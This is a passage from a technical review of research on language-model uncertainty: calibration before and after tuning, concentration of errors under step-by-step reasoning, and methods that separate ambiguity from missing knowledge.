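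Asking a different model also helps detect self-consistent errors. Of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6%. Adding a second model's activations to the probe raised its AUROC on these errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

### High agreement on a wrong answer

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found the same problem on harder questions. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

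On GPQA, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer made up 89% of samples on average and was right 48% of the time. At least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of the results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini had lower average agreement (82%) but slightly higher accuracy (52%). On AIME, which has a thousand possible answers per question instead of four, GPT-4.1's average agreement fell to 46%, still well above its accuracy of 17%.

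Samples on GPQA agreed partly because of the options' letters, not their content. Ding took 48 questions, 12 with each letter as the correct answer, and drew 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 more in each of two random orders. If agreement reflected only the content, a model should choose the same option whichever letter it has. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer was the same option in all three orders on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, regardless of which option was there, compared with 25% for an even spread.

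Shuffling also lowered the majority answer's accuracy, from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. With 48 questions the margins of error overlap, so the drop is only suggestive. Because answers can change with the ordering, fifty identical replies to one ordering can overstate a model's certainty about the content. Pooling samples over several orderings would give a wider distribution that probably reflects the model's uncertainty better.

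These data also call for caution because the participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record which release of each model they used. Ding repeated the comparison between GPT-4.1 and mini on 48 GPQA questions with a fixed prompt and recorded releases. Agreement was again 89% and 82%, and both models were right 48% of the time. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer in the key, which would make a model look confidently wrong when it is right.

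A smaller check with Anthropic's Claude models suggested that different companies' models share some of these errors. Of 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on ten, compared with about five predicted by Ding's model of chance. This may not conflict with the small overlap that Tan and colleagues found, because the measures differ. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, while an open-ended question allows many more. An error in the answer key would also cause two models that chose the correct option to be marked wrong together.

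Ding's study also has no base models. It shows that agreement can be a poor guide to correctness in tuned models, but not whether tuning is the cause.

### Comparing matched pairs

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the four answer letters and used the same plain prompt for both versions, so the figures below reflect a change in the weights, not the format.

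| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Calibration error, base → tuned | Brier score, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.12 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 70% | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 82% | 0.04 → 0.11 | 0.11 → 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 57% | 0.06 → 0.38 | 0.20 → 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.10 → 0.22 | 0.14 → 0.23 |

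On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, raised calibration error by another 2.7 points. The increase in calibration error ranged from about 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 32 for Gemma 3 4B. The tuned Gemma 3 4B had a Brier score of 0.38, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%.

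Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 models and concluded instead that tuning's effect on calibration is inconsistent. The task was to sort requests to a voice assistant into categories such as setting an alarm. Calibration error was higher after tuning in five of eight base and tuned pairs. It fell in the other three, from 0.22 to 0.09 for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.17 to 0.07 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.40 to 0.33 for Llama 3.1 8B.

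This is a reason not to assume that every tuned model is worse calibrated, but the evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests. The calibration results cover 500 requests from one dataset. Ganesh and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the probability of the exact text of its most likely reply, without adding the probabilities of other wordings of the same category. They also gave the models no worked examples. A base model that doesn't follow the requested format can lose both accuracy and probability for reasons unrelated to what it knows, and learning to follow instructions would then improve its calibration score.

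The effect of tuning on calibration depends heavily on the test, since the Qwen2.5 and Llama models that improved in the earlier comparison did worse in another. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on MMLU and two easier multiple-choice tests. Calibration error, measured from the probabilities of the answer options, rose after tuning in all nine combinations of model and test.

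Results for stated confidence are less uniform. When Proskurina and colleagues asked the models for a percentage, the calibration error fell after tuning in six of the nine combinations. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it rose in all six of their pairs, but they asked about every option, not just the one the model had chosen. They also found that tuned models stated more confidence in an answer when it appeared as the model's own reply than when the user supplied it. The average difference was between 16 and 27 percentage points, depending on how they asked.

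### How much of the change to attribute to tuning

Comparisons of a model before and after tuning are easy to misread because tuning usually changes accuracy as well as variability. If a model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, any gain in accuracy lowers its calibration error, even though its samples vary no more than before. A gain in accuracy also justifies some increase in agreement among samples.

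Proper scores partly address this difficulty. Accuracy improved in all six of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' pairs, but the Brier score worsened in each. The tuned models' probabilities were worse forecasts overall, and their greater accuracy did not make up for their added confidence.

The clearest cases are models whose accuracy barely changed. Proskurina and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.8% on MMLU before tuning and 71.7% after. Its entropy over the answer options, on a scale where an even spread scores 1, fell from 0.43 to 0.13, and its calibration error rose from 4 points to 21. Mistral 7B's accuracy went from 59.6% to 59.7%, while its entropy fell from 0.68 to 0.33 and its calibration error rose from 1 point to 22.

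Calibration error rose by 17 to 21 points after tuning, which means that most of the added confidence was unjustified. Constant accuracy alone would not show this, because a tuned model's answers could justifiably vary less if it had become better at distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't. But a model that changed only in this way would have stayed calibrated.

After tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 64% to 68%, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.5 points to 6. If all the tuned model's miscalibration was overconfidence, its average confidence rose from about 64% to 74%, and higher accuracy accounts for roughly four of those ten points.

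These comparisons measure the combined effect of everything a developer did between releasing the base model and the tuned one, which can include new data as well as preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Separating the effects of the stages requires intermediate checkpoints, which developers seldom release. Qwen3-14B, the model with the sharpest collapse in Liu's test, has no public version that stops after supervised fine-tuning, so nobody outside the company can tell which stage caused the collapse.

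## Experiments that switch step-by-step reasoning on and off

The effect of reasoning is easier to isolate than the effect of a tuning stage, because some models can answer the same question with or without a long chain of thought. Experiments on these models show that reasoning makes sampled answers agree more, whether or not they are correct.

### One set of weights, two modes

Reasoning models usually differ from ordinary ones in training data, tuning, tokenizer and size, so any of these could explain a difference in how much their answers vary. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoids this problem by turning reasoning on and off in a single open model, Qwen3, while keeping the weights, prompt and sampling settings the same. The "off" setting places an empty reasoning block before the reply, and Qwen3's developers trained the model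 to answer directly after such a block (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026).

The design rules out differences in model size and training. It also keeps multiple-choice options in the same order, although a preference for a particular letter could still be stronger in one mode than in the other.

Turning the switch off reduces Qwen3's reasoning but does not eliminate it. Qwen3 still wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem with the switch off, including visible working, compared with about 6,300 with it on. Qwen3 learned both modes in training, so the results might differ in a model trained another way.

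Althoubi drew eight samples per problem from each of eight models at a temperature of 0.6, for a total of 74,944 samples. Half came from Qwen3, at 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, with step-by-step reasoning on and off. The 1,171 problems came from five benchmarks. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain mathematics problems with open-ended answers, while GPQA Diamond has four options per question and MMLU-Pro has ten.

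### How often wrong answers coincide

Suppose three of eight samples are right, and the other five say 12, 12, 12, 12 and 15. Five wrong answers form ten pairs, and six of those pairs match, so two wrong answers drawn at random coincide 60% of the time. Althoubi calls this the collision index. If n samples are wrong and n(a) of them give the wrong answer a, it is

C = Σ n(a)[n(a) − 1] / [n(n − 1)].

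The index is 0 when all the wrong answers differ and 1 when they are all the same. Right answers don't enter the formula, so a gain in accuracy doesn't automatically raise the index.

Accuracy can still distort the comparison by changing which problems are included. The index requires at least two wrong samples per problem, and on MATH-500 the 8-billion-parameter model met this requirement on 117 problems with reasoning off but only 25 with it on. Those 25 are presumably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers.

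| Benchmark | Qwen3 size | Collision index, off → on | Same, on problems both modes get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.37 → 0.46 |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.30 → 0.49 | 0.30 → 0.45 |
| AIME | 8B | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.13 → 0.26 |
| AIME | 32B | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.14 → 0.27 |
| AMC | 32B | 0.16 → 0.59 | too few problems |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.77 |
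| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.65 → 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.62 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.59 → 0.77 | 0.68 → 0.77 |

The evidence for an effect is the consistent direction of the change across two models and five benchmarks. The index rose in all ten comparisons, and it also rose on the shared problems in all nine comparisons that had enough of them. If the switch had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten would rise by chance about once in a thousand times. They are not fully independent, because the two model sizes answered the same questions. Most of the individual differences are also uncertain, since only three of the nine 95% intervals on the shared problems exclude zero.

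Althoubi also reports that on the open-ended benchmarks, reasoning cut the number of distinct answers to 43–65% of the number without it. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to produce different wrong answers. Mistakes in the answer key could also exaggerate the main result. If the key is wrong, a model that reliably finds the true answer appears to repeat an error, and reasoning would make that happen more often.

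Even so, the result helps explain why some errors recur in every sample, a question that Tan and colleagues' work on such errors left open. Training cannot be the whole explanation if a model with the same weights repeats its errors more after reasoning.

### Why voting loses so little

Concentrated errors should make majority voting less useful. In the example above, the wrong answer 12 beats the right answer by four votes to three. If the five wrong answers had all been different, the right answer would have won by three votes to one.

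The data appear to confirm this only if the gains are measured in percentage points. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors in both the four reasoning models and the four others. Accuracy rose less in the reasoning models, by an average of 1.1 points compared with 3.5, because they had far fewer errors to correct.

Voting would have lost more if reasoning had not also made the model right more often. When most samples are right, the vote is almost always right, however the errors are distributed. The concentration of errors therefore matters mainly on problems where fewer than half the samples are right. Averaged over the ten comparisons, these made up 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. On some of them every sample is wrong, so voting cannot help.

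On problems where some, but fewer than half, of the samples were right, voting gave the right answer less often with reasoning on. The rate fell from 13% to 7% for the smaller Qwen3 and from 20% to 15% for the larger. One would expect concentrated errors to cause such a drop, but there were too few of these problems to establish it.

### Justified and unjustified narrowing together

On AIME, reasoning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 19% to 72%. Its samples agree more on many problems because more of them are right, so the extra agreement on those problems is justified. On problems the model gets wrong both with and without reasoning, the chance that two wrong answers match doubled from 0.13 to 0.26. The extra agreement on these problems makes a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

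The two-sample scoring rule weighs these effects against each other, since a pair scores 1 if either answer is right, −1 if two wrong answers match and 0 otherwise. If w is the chance that both are wrong and c is the chance that two such answers coincide, the average score is

1 − w(1 + c).

Reasoning lowers w and raises c. On AIME, the accuracies alone are enough to determine which effect is larger. With reasoning off, 81% of the smaller model's samples are wrong, so both samples in a pair are wrong at least 65% of the time, and the score cannot exceed 0.35. With reasoning on, 28% of its samples are wrong, so the score would be at least 0.44 even if every pair of wrong answers coincided. Reasoning therefore improved the answer distribution as a forecast, even though it concentrated the errors. On GPQA Diamond, where accuracy rose only from 50% to 63%, the same calculation cannot determine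 which effect is larger.

A higher collision index doesn't prove overconfidence, because a calibrated model that gives one answer 90% of the time will still be wrong on a tenth of such questions, and nearly all its errors on them will coincide. How well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones is better evidence. For the smaller model, the AUROC fell from 0.95 with reasoning off to 0.92 with it on for MATH-500, and from 0.87 to 0.81 for the other four benchmarks together. The larger model showed similar declines. Agreement was still informative with reasoning on, but slightly less so. These figures measure ranking, not calibration.

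### Forecasts before and after a chain

A model asked to answer immediately gives one forecast, and the same model asked after it has written a chain of thought gives another. Let x be the question, z a chain and y the answer. Samples drawn in fresh conversations with reasoning on follow

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over all the chains the model might write. Each answer depends on its own chain, so the last factor can be close to 1 even when the total is not.

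Suppose half of a model's reasoning chains lead to A and half to B, and each chain makes its conclusion 99% likely. The entropy over answers is only 0.06 nats after any one chain, but across fresh chains it is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two answers. Someone who looks only at the probability of the final answer token would miss that a second attempt has an even chance of reaching the other answer. To measure the model's uncertainty about the question, researchers have to sample new chains as well as new answers.

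Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, measured the distribution of answers a model gives after a single chain of reasoning. They stopped the model after each line of reasoning and sampled 128 answers. The number of distinct answers typically fell to one as the chain grew. Accuracy often levelled off early, sometimes within the first 10% to 20% of the token budget. On many problems the model could not solve, its uncertainty about the first token of the answer never stabilised.

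*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) treats the fall in entropy from the first forecast to the second as the information a reasoning chain provides about the answer. A correct calculation justifies a narrower forecast because it works out something the model had not yet derived, but an arithmetic error can narrow the forecast just as much.

Althoubi found a sign of the problem in the smaller Qwen3 model, using a formula that combined six signals to predict whether an answer was right. A high answer-token probability counted towards predicting a right answer when reasoning was off, but against it when reasoning was on. This reversal did not occur in the larger model.

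### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Different kinds of training affect these forecasts differently. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of one tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same mathematics problems. The supervised version learned from a larger model's worked solutions that had the right final answer. The reinforcement learning version received a reward for each right answer. The distilled version wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each token in them.

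Their confidence measure is how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are, not how spread out its answers are. They computed it just before the first token of reasoning, in a moving window during reasoning, and as an average over the finished chain. They tested whether the value before reasoning predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote. After reasoning, they tested whether keeping only the most confident tenth of chains improved the vote.

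| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all chains voting | Accuracy, most confident 10% voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distilled | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the version trained by reinforcement learning tended to be more confident on problems it went on to fail. Its confidence became useful after it had settled on an approach in its chain of reasoning, and filtering by confidence at that stage added 5.4 points. By contrast, the distilled version's early confidence was the most informative of the four, but late in the chain it became more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones.

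The researchers abandoned reasoning chains partway through if their confidence fell below a threshold. This worked best for the supervised version, whose accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 18.8% to 26.9% while it used 30% of the tokens.

Li and colleagues describe these as differences in calibration, but their tests mostly measure ranking. Their averages also give small benchmarks, including two years of AIME with 30 problems each, the same weight as large ones. Filtering leaves fewer votes, which can lower accuracy by itself. Still, the results show that one model's confidence can be informative at one point in a chain and misleading at another.

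*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) tracked token-level uncertainty during reasoning chains in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Uncertainty fell in chains that ended in wrong answers as well as right ones, so a fall alone is not a sign of success. It fell more steeply in chains that ended in right answers, and the shape of the decline predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.81.

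Reasoning looks more beneficial when confidence is measured by what the model states. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that Qwen3's stated confidence was much better calibrated with reasoning on. However, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated confidence was generally a better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right, both for models with reasoning and for those without.

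### When longer reasoning widens the answers

Longer reasoning can eventually make a model's answers more varied. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made small reasoning models continue past their natural stopping point by replacing the end-of-reasoning marker with "Wait". With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they sampled several answers after each extended chain. On MATH-500, average entropy rose from 0.02 at the natural stopping point, after about 2,700 tokens, to 0.12 at 5,000 tokens and 3.0 at 16,000. Accuracy rose slightly from 83.2%, then fell to 78.3%.

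Much of the last increase in entropy probably comes from different wordings of the same answer. At 78.3% accuracy, an average entropy of 3.0 would otherwise require the wrong answers to be spread over more than a thousand values per question. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the extra reasoning did harm. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that reasoning models often reach the right answer, continue and then abandon it, which may explain the fall.

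Reasoning chains that grow long on their own are also less consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) split each GPQA question's samples at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but in the longer half a larger share of the error came from variation between samples rather than from a repeated mistake. Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced that share in most models. A chain that grows long on its own may therefore be a sign that the question is hard for the model, rather than the cause of the inconsistency.

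Effort settings seem to matter less than whether reasoning is on or off. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 5 answered 18 dilemmas 40 times each at every effort level, and the distribution of its choices did not visibly change. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) found that higher effort did not consistently increase the overlap between repeated product recommendations. Neither task has an answer key, so these results show only that more effort does not necessarily make a model's answers less varied.

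## Experiments with ambiguous and incomplete questions

A model's sampled answers can vary as much when it has learned several valid answers to a question as when it is guessing. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by clarifying the question, by showing the model an earlier answer, and by training it on pairs of answers. Clarification detects ambiguous questions moderately well, but none of these methods can yet reliably measure how much of the variation in a deployed model's answers comes from missing knowledge.

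### Why entropy misleads

If someone asks for one component of the fire triangle, "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" are all correct. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, estimated a target distribution for such questions by counting how often the relevant facts occur together in text. The counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which give probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The entropy of this distribution is 1.1, almost the maximum for three answers. A model that matched it exactly would have about the same entropy as one guessing evenly among three candidates when only one is right.

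Let p* be the target and p the model's answer distribution. As in pretraining, the model's average log loss is the target's entropy, H(p*), plus the divergence KL(p*‖p). Tomov and colleagues use this divergence as their measure of ignorance. If only one answer is right, the target's entropy is zero, and ignorance is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that answer. High entropy in p guarantees ignorance in this case, because a spread-out distribution can't give any answer much probability. Low entropy in p usually means little ignorance if the model's average loss is low, because a model that was often confidently wrong would have a high loss.

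Neither link holds when several answers may be valid. Whatever distribution a model produces, the target might match it exactly, so that the model's ignorance is zero, or might put all its probability on the model's least likely answer. With K possible answers, the model gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K, so its ignorance would be at least ln K. For the fire triangle probabilities, ignorance could be zero or −ln 0.29, about 1.24, and no formula applied to those probabilities alone can show which. Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem, because three models that each put all their probability on a different component disagree as much as possible, yet their average nearly matches the target.

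On two datasets with such targets, the usual uncertainty measures performed close to chance. The targets are debatable because matching the frequencies in text is a stricter standard than giving a valid answer. A model that always answers "oxygen" is always right, but its KL divergence from the target is infinite. The test therefore shows only that entropy is a poor guide to how far a model is from those frequencies.

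*Why Don't You Know?* judged individual replies instead. Its researchers wrote 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one question had a single correct answer, one had more than one ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacked the context needed to answer it. Three tuned models with 8 to 14 billion parameters almost never asked for the missing context, and instead chose an interpretation and answered.

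No method detected errors best in every setting. On the single-answer questions, the best detectors combined agreement among samples with token probabilities. When several answers were valid, token probabilities alone could do better, because disagreement among samples no longer suggested a mistake. Asking the model how confident it was worked well on a mix of clear and incomplete questions, especially with the largest model. But that test counted any direct answer to an incomplete question as an error, so it partly measured whether the confidence score could detect missing context.

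### Comparing clarified versions of a question

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, resolve the ambiguity before sampling. A language model first writes several clarifications, each giving the question one possible reading. The model under test then answers each clarified version several times, and the software groups the answers by meaning and pools them. The entropy of the pooled answers splits exactly into two parts:

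H(Y) = I(Y; C) + average of H(Y | C),

where Y is the answer and C is the clarification. The last term is the spread within each reading. The term I(Y; C), called mutual information, measures how much the answers differ between readings.

Suppose a user asks when *The Office* ended. A well-informed model treats the British and American series as equally likely readings, and it always answers 2003 for the first and 2013 for the second. The pooled answers are half 2003 and half 2013, so their entropy is one bit, or 0.69 nats. All of this entropy comes from the difference between readings, because the model is certain of the answer under each one.

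Now suppose the user specifies the American series, and the model answers 2012 half the time and 2013 the other half. The total entropy is again one bit, but the question has only one reading, so all the entropy is within that reading. Looking up the date would resolve it, whereas the first case required knowing which series the user meant.

| Model's answers | Total, in bits | Between readings | Within readings |
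|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings, each answered with certainty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One reading, answered 50:50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two readings, each answered 90:10, with no answers in common | 1.47 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Two readings, "2013" given for both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people labeled questions as ambiguous or clear. The difference between readings was greater for a random ambiguous question than for a random clear one 72% of the time, compared with 55% for semantic entropy. When the researchers supplied the dataset's clarifications, the figure rose to 90%, which suggests that the main difficulty is finding the possible readings. However, 90% may be too high, because the dataset provides alternative readings only for questions it labels as ambiguous.

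Sorting answers into groups treats any two answers as either the same or different. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, allow degrees of similarity. They put the similarity of every pair of answers into a matrix, divide the matrix by the number of answers, and compute entropy from its eigenvalues, which then sum to 1. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two unrelated answers have an entropy of one bit, two identical answers have zero, and two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have 0.47 bits. They then split the entropy into a part within readings and a part between readings, as before.

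### When answers hide the ambiguity

The last row of the table shows a weakness of both versions. A model that knows only the American series might answer 2013 whichever series the user means, and the ambiguity would not show up in the measurement. Conversely, if two clarifications mean the same thing but their wording leads the model to different answers, a clear question looks ambiguous. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, therefore do not use the answers. They generate clarifications, merge those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy of the resulting readings.

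Averaged over three benchmarks, this approach detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 63.3%, compared with 60.9% for the best method that used answers. It also used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. On AmbigQA the two approaches were nearly tied, at 67.0% and 66.7%. The largest gain, about five points, came on turning questions into database queries, where many different queries can be correct for one reading of a question. The spectral method of Walha and colleagues did worse than the original clarification method on AmbigQA with all three models, but better on questions about images.

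Nahum and colleagues kept the clarifications fixed and switched to a smaller model for the answers, to show that a model's ignorance affects the answer-based estimates. This lowered AUROC by up to 4.2 points on AmbigQA, although one smaller model did better than its larger counterpart on the database task. They also argued that the two parts of the entropy should be independent, but found correlations of up to about 0.5 between them.

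The correlation is weaker evidence because ambiguous questions may also be harder. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found that all five models they tested were less accurate on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions than on its clear ones, even though any listed answer counted as correct.

Judging ambiguity without considering the answers also flags questions whose ambiguity doesn't affect the answer. "What is the tallest building in the world?" could mean tallest by highest occupied floor or by highest tip. If both readings lead to the same building, someone who wants only its name has no reason to clarify the question.

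### Showing the model an earlier answer

In 2024, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed a method that does not require clarifications. It puts one of the model's earlier answers into the prompt, asks the question again, and measures how strongly the second answer depends on the first. The score is the KL divergence between the actual frequencies of answer pairs and the frequencies that would occur if the two answers were independent. As Staliūnaitė and colleagues explain, the method assumes that the earlier answer will affect the second if the model lacks knowledge, but not if the answers vary because several are valid.

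For example, a model asked to name a princess in *Frozen* might say Elsa or Anna with equal probability, whichever answer is already in its prompt. Each of the four possible pairs of earlier and new answers then has a probability of 25%, and the score is zero. A model guessing between 2012 and 2013 might repeat the date in its prompt 90% of the time. The two matching pairs then have a probability of 45% each and the other two 5% each, for a score of 0.53 bits. Without an earlier answer in the prompt, the model's answers would have one bit of entropy in both cases.

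The assumption can easily fail. When the prompt contains "Elsa", a model that knows both princesses may answer "Anna" to avoid repetition. If it switches 90% of the time, its score is also 0.53. A model whose guesses don't depend on the answer in its prompt scores zero. The method therefore measures how much an answer in the prompt changes the model's output, which may have little to do with what the model knows.

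Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested whether the score could identify wrong answers, using a scale on which 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random and 1 is perfect. With Qwen3-14B, it reached 0.01 on AmbigQA and 0.20 on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy, which does not separate the sources of spread, reached 0.42 and 0.64. The method thus did worst on AmbigQA, the most ambiguous dataset, where it should have had the greatest advantage.

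### Training on pairs of answers

An earlier answer is more informative if it comes from an expert. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on two independent expert answers to each question and lets it see the first while predicting the second. The paper compares this to copying from a neighbour, which doesn't help a student who already knows how experts would answer.

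Suppose a model predicts heads with a probability of 50%. The coin may be fair, or it may come from a batch in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10%, and the model can't tell them apart. With a fair coin, seeing one toss doesn't change the prediction for the next. With a biased one, seeing heads raises the probability of heads on the next toss to

(0.9² + 0.1²)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82.

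Johnson and colleagues measure the model's ignorance about an answer y as

V(y) = p(y) [p(y | y) − p(y)],

where p(y | y) is the probability of y after the model has seen y once. The result is 0 for the fair coin and 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16 for the biased ones. The true probabilities are each 0.4 away from the prediction, and 0.4² is also 0.16. Johnson and colleagues prove that this match is general. If a model is calibrated on pairs, V equals the average squared error of its single-answer probabilities, over questions that it can't tell apart.

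For a question with one right answer, both experts give the same answer, so p(y | y) is 1 and V is p(1 − p), meaning all the spread is counted as ignorance. If experts interpret an ambiguous question differently, their answers vary independently, so a model that has learned the proportions can't predict one answer any better after seeing the other.

The first test used small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The best model trained on pairs predicted that its squared error would be 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. A standard ensemble of eight networks predicted 0.014, but its actual error was 0.053. On a harder version with scrambled images, the pair-trained model predicted 0.153 and its actual error was 0.150, while the ensemble still predicted 0.014 although its error had risen to 0.148. Networks with the same blind spots agreed with one another, so their agreement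 was not evidence that their predictions were accurate.

In the second test, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Many statements are true of each digit, so the model's answers should vary even when it knows the digit. For a statement y, the ratio p(y)/p(y | y) should be 1 when the model knows how often experts would give that statement, and lower when it doesn't. In theory, the share of false statements is at most 1 minus this ratio, and this bound usually held. However, some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few were around 10,000.

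The pairs method has the strongest mathematical guarantee of the three, but it requires two independent expert answers for each training question. The test used a language model with only 19 million parameters and a single artificial task, so the results don't show whether the method would work in a general-purpose model. Further tuning could also break the calibration that the guarantee depends on.

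### Do ambiguity measures predict errors?

When a question is ambiguous, disagreement among a model's answers is less likely to mean a mistake, so knowing about the ambiguity should help to interpret the disagreement. Hou and colleagues' clarification method detected errors better than semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 72% against 64% on factual questions and 90% against 88% on grade-school mathematics. But those figures use the total entropy across rephrased questions, so they do not show that separating the entropy due to ambiguity from the rest helped.

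Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training small networks to predict errors from uncertainty measures. They then added human or machine labels of ambiguity, or a classifier's estimate of it. The scores below are for Qwen3-14B, on the scale where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset and uncertainty measures | No ambiguity information | Ambiguity labels | Estimated ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
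| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| AmbigQA, all six measures | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA, all six measures | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

When semantic entropy was the only uncertainty measure used to predict errors, adding estimated ambiguity helped more than adding the labels the ambiguity classifier was trained to reproduce. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Another likely reason is that the classifier uses other uncertainty measures, so its output also contains information about errors unrelated to ambiguity. The gains were small when the error predictor already had all six measures, which supports this explanation. Tuning models to represent several plausible answers made their errors only marginally easier to predict.

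Separating the sources of spread can't recover an answer that the model never gives. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) uses clarified questions to build a set of answers meant to include the right one at a chosen rate, but enlarging the set doesn't help if the right answer is missing from all the samples. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the sets contained the right answer 65% of the time on average. The rate was 74% on questions where a classifier had predicted that the samples would include the right answer. Weighting the within-reading spread separately produced sets about the same size as ignoring it, so the separation brought little practical benefit there.

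### What counts as epistemic?

Researchers sometimes give the same mathematical term opposite labels, "epistemic" in one paper and "aleatoric" in another. An ensemble's entropy splits into disagreement between models, usually called epistemic, and the average spread within each model, called aleatoric. Hou and colleagues vary the question instead of the model, so they call disagreement between readings of the question aleatoric and the spread within each reading epistemic.

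| Approach | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of models | Disagreement between models | Average spread within a model |
| Clarified questions (Hou and colleagues) | Average spread within a reading | Disagreement between readings |
| Known target (Tomov and colleagues) | KL divergence from the target | Entropy of the target |
| Pairs of answers (Johnson and colleagues) | Variance in the true probabilities that the model can't predict | Variation among expert answers that remains |

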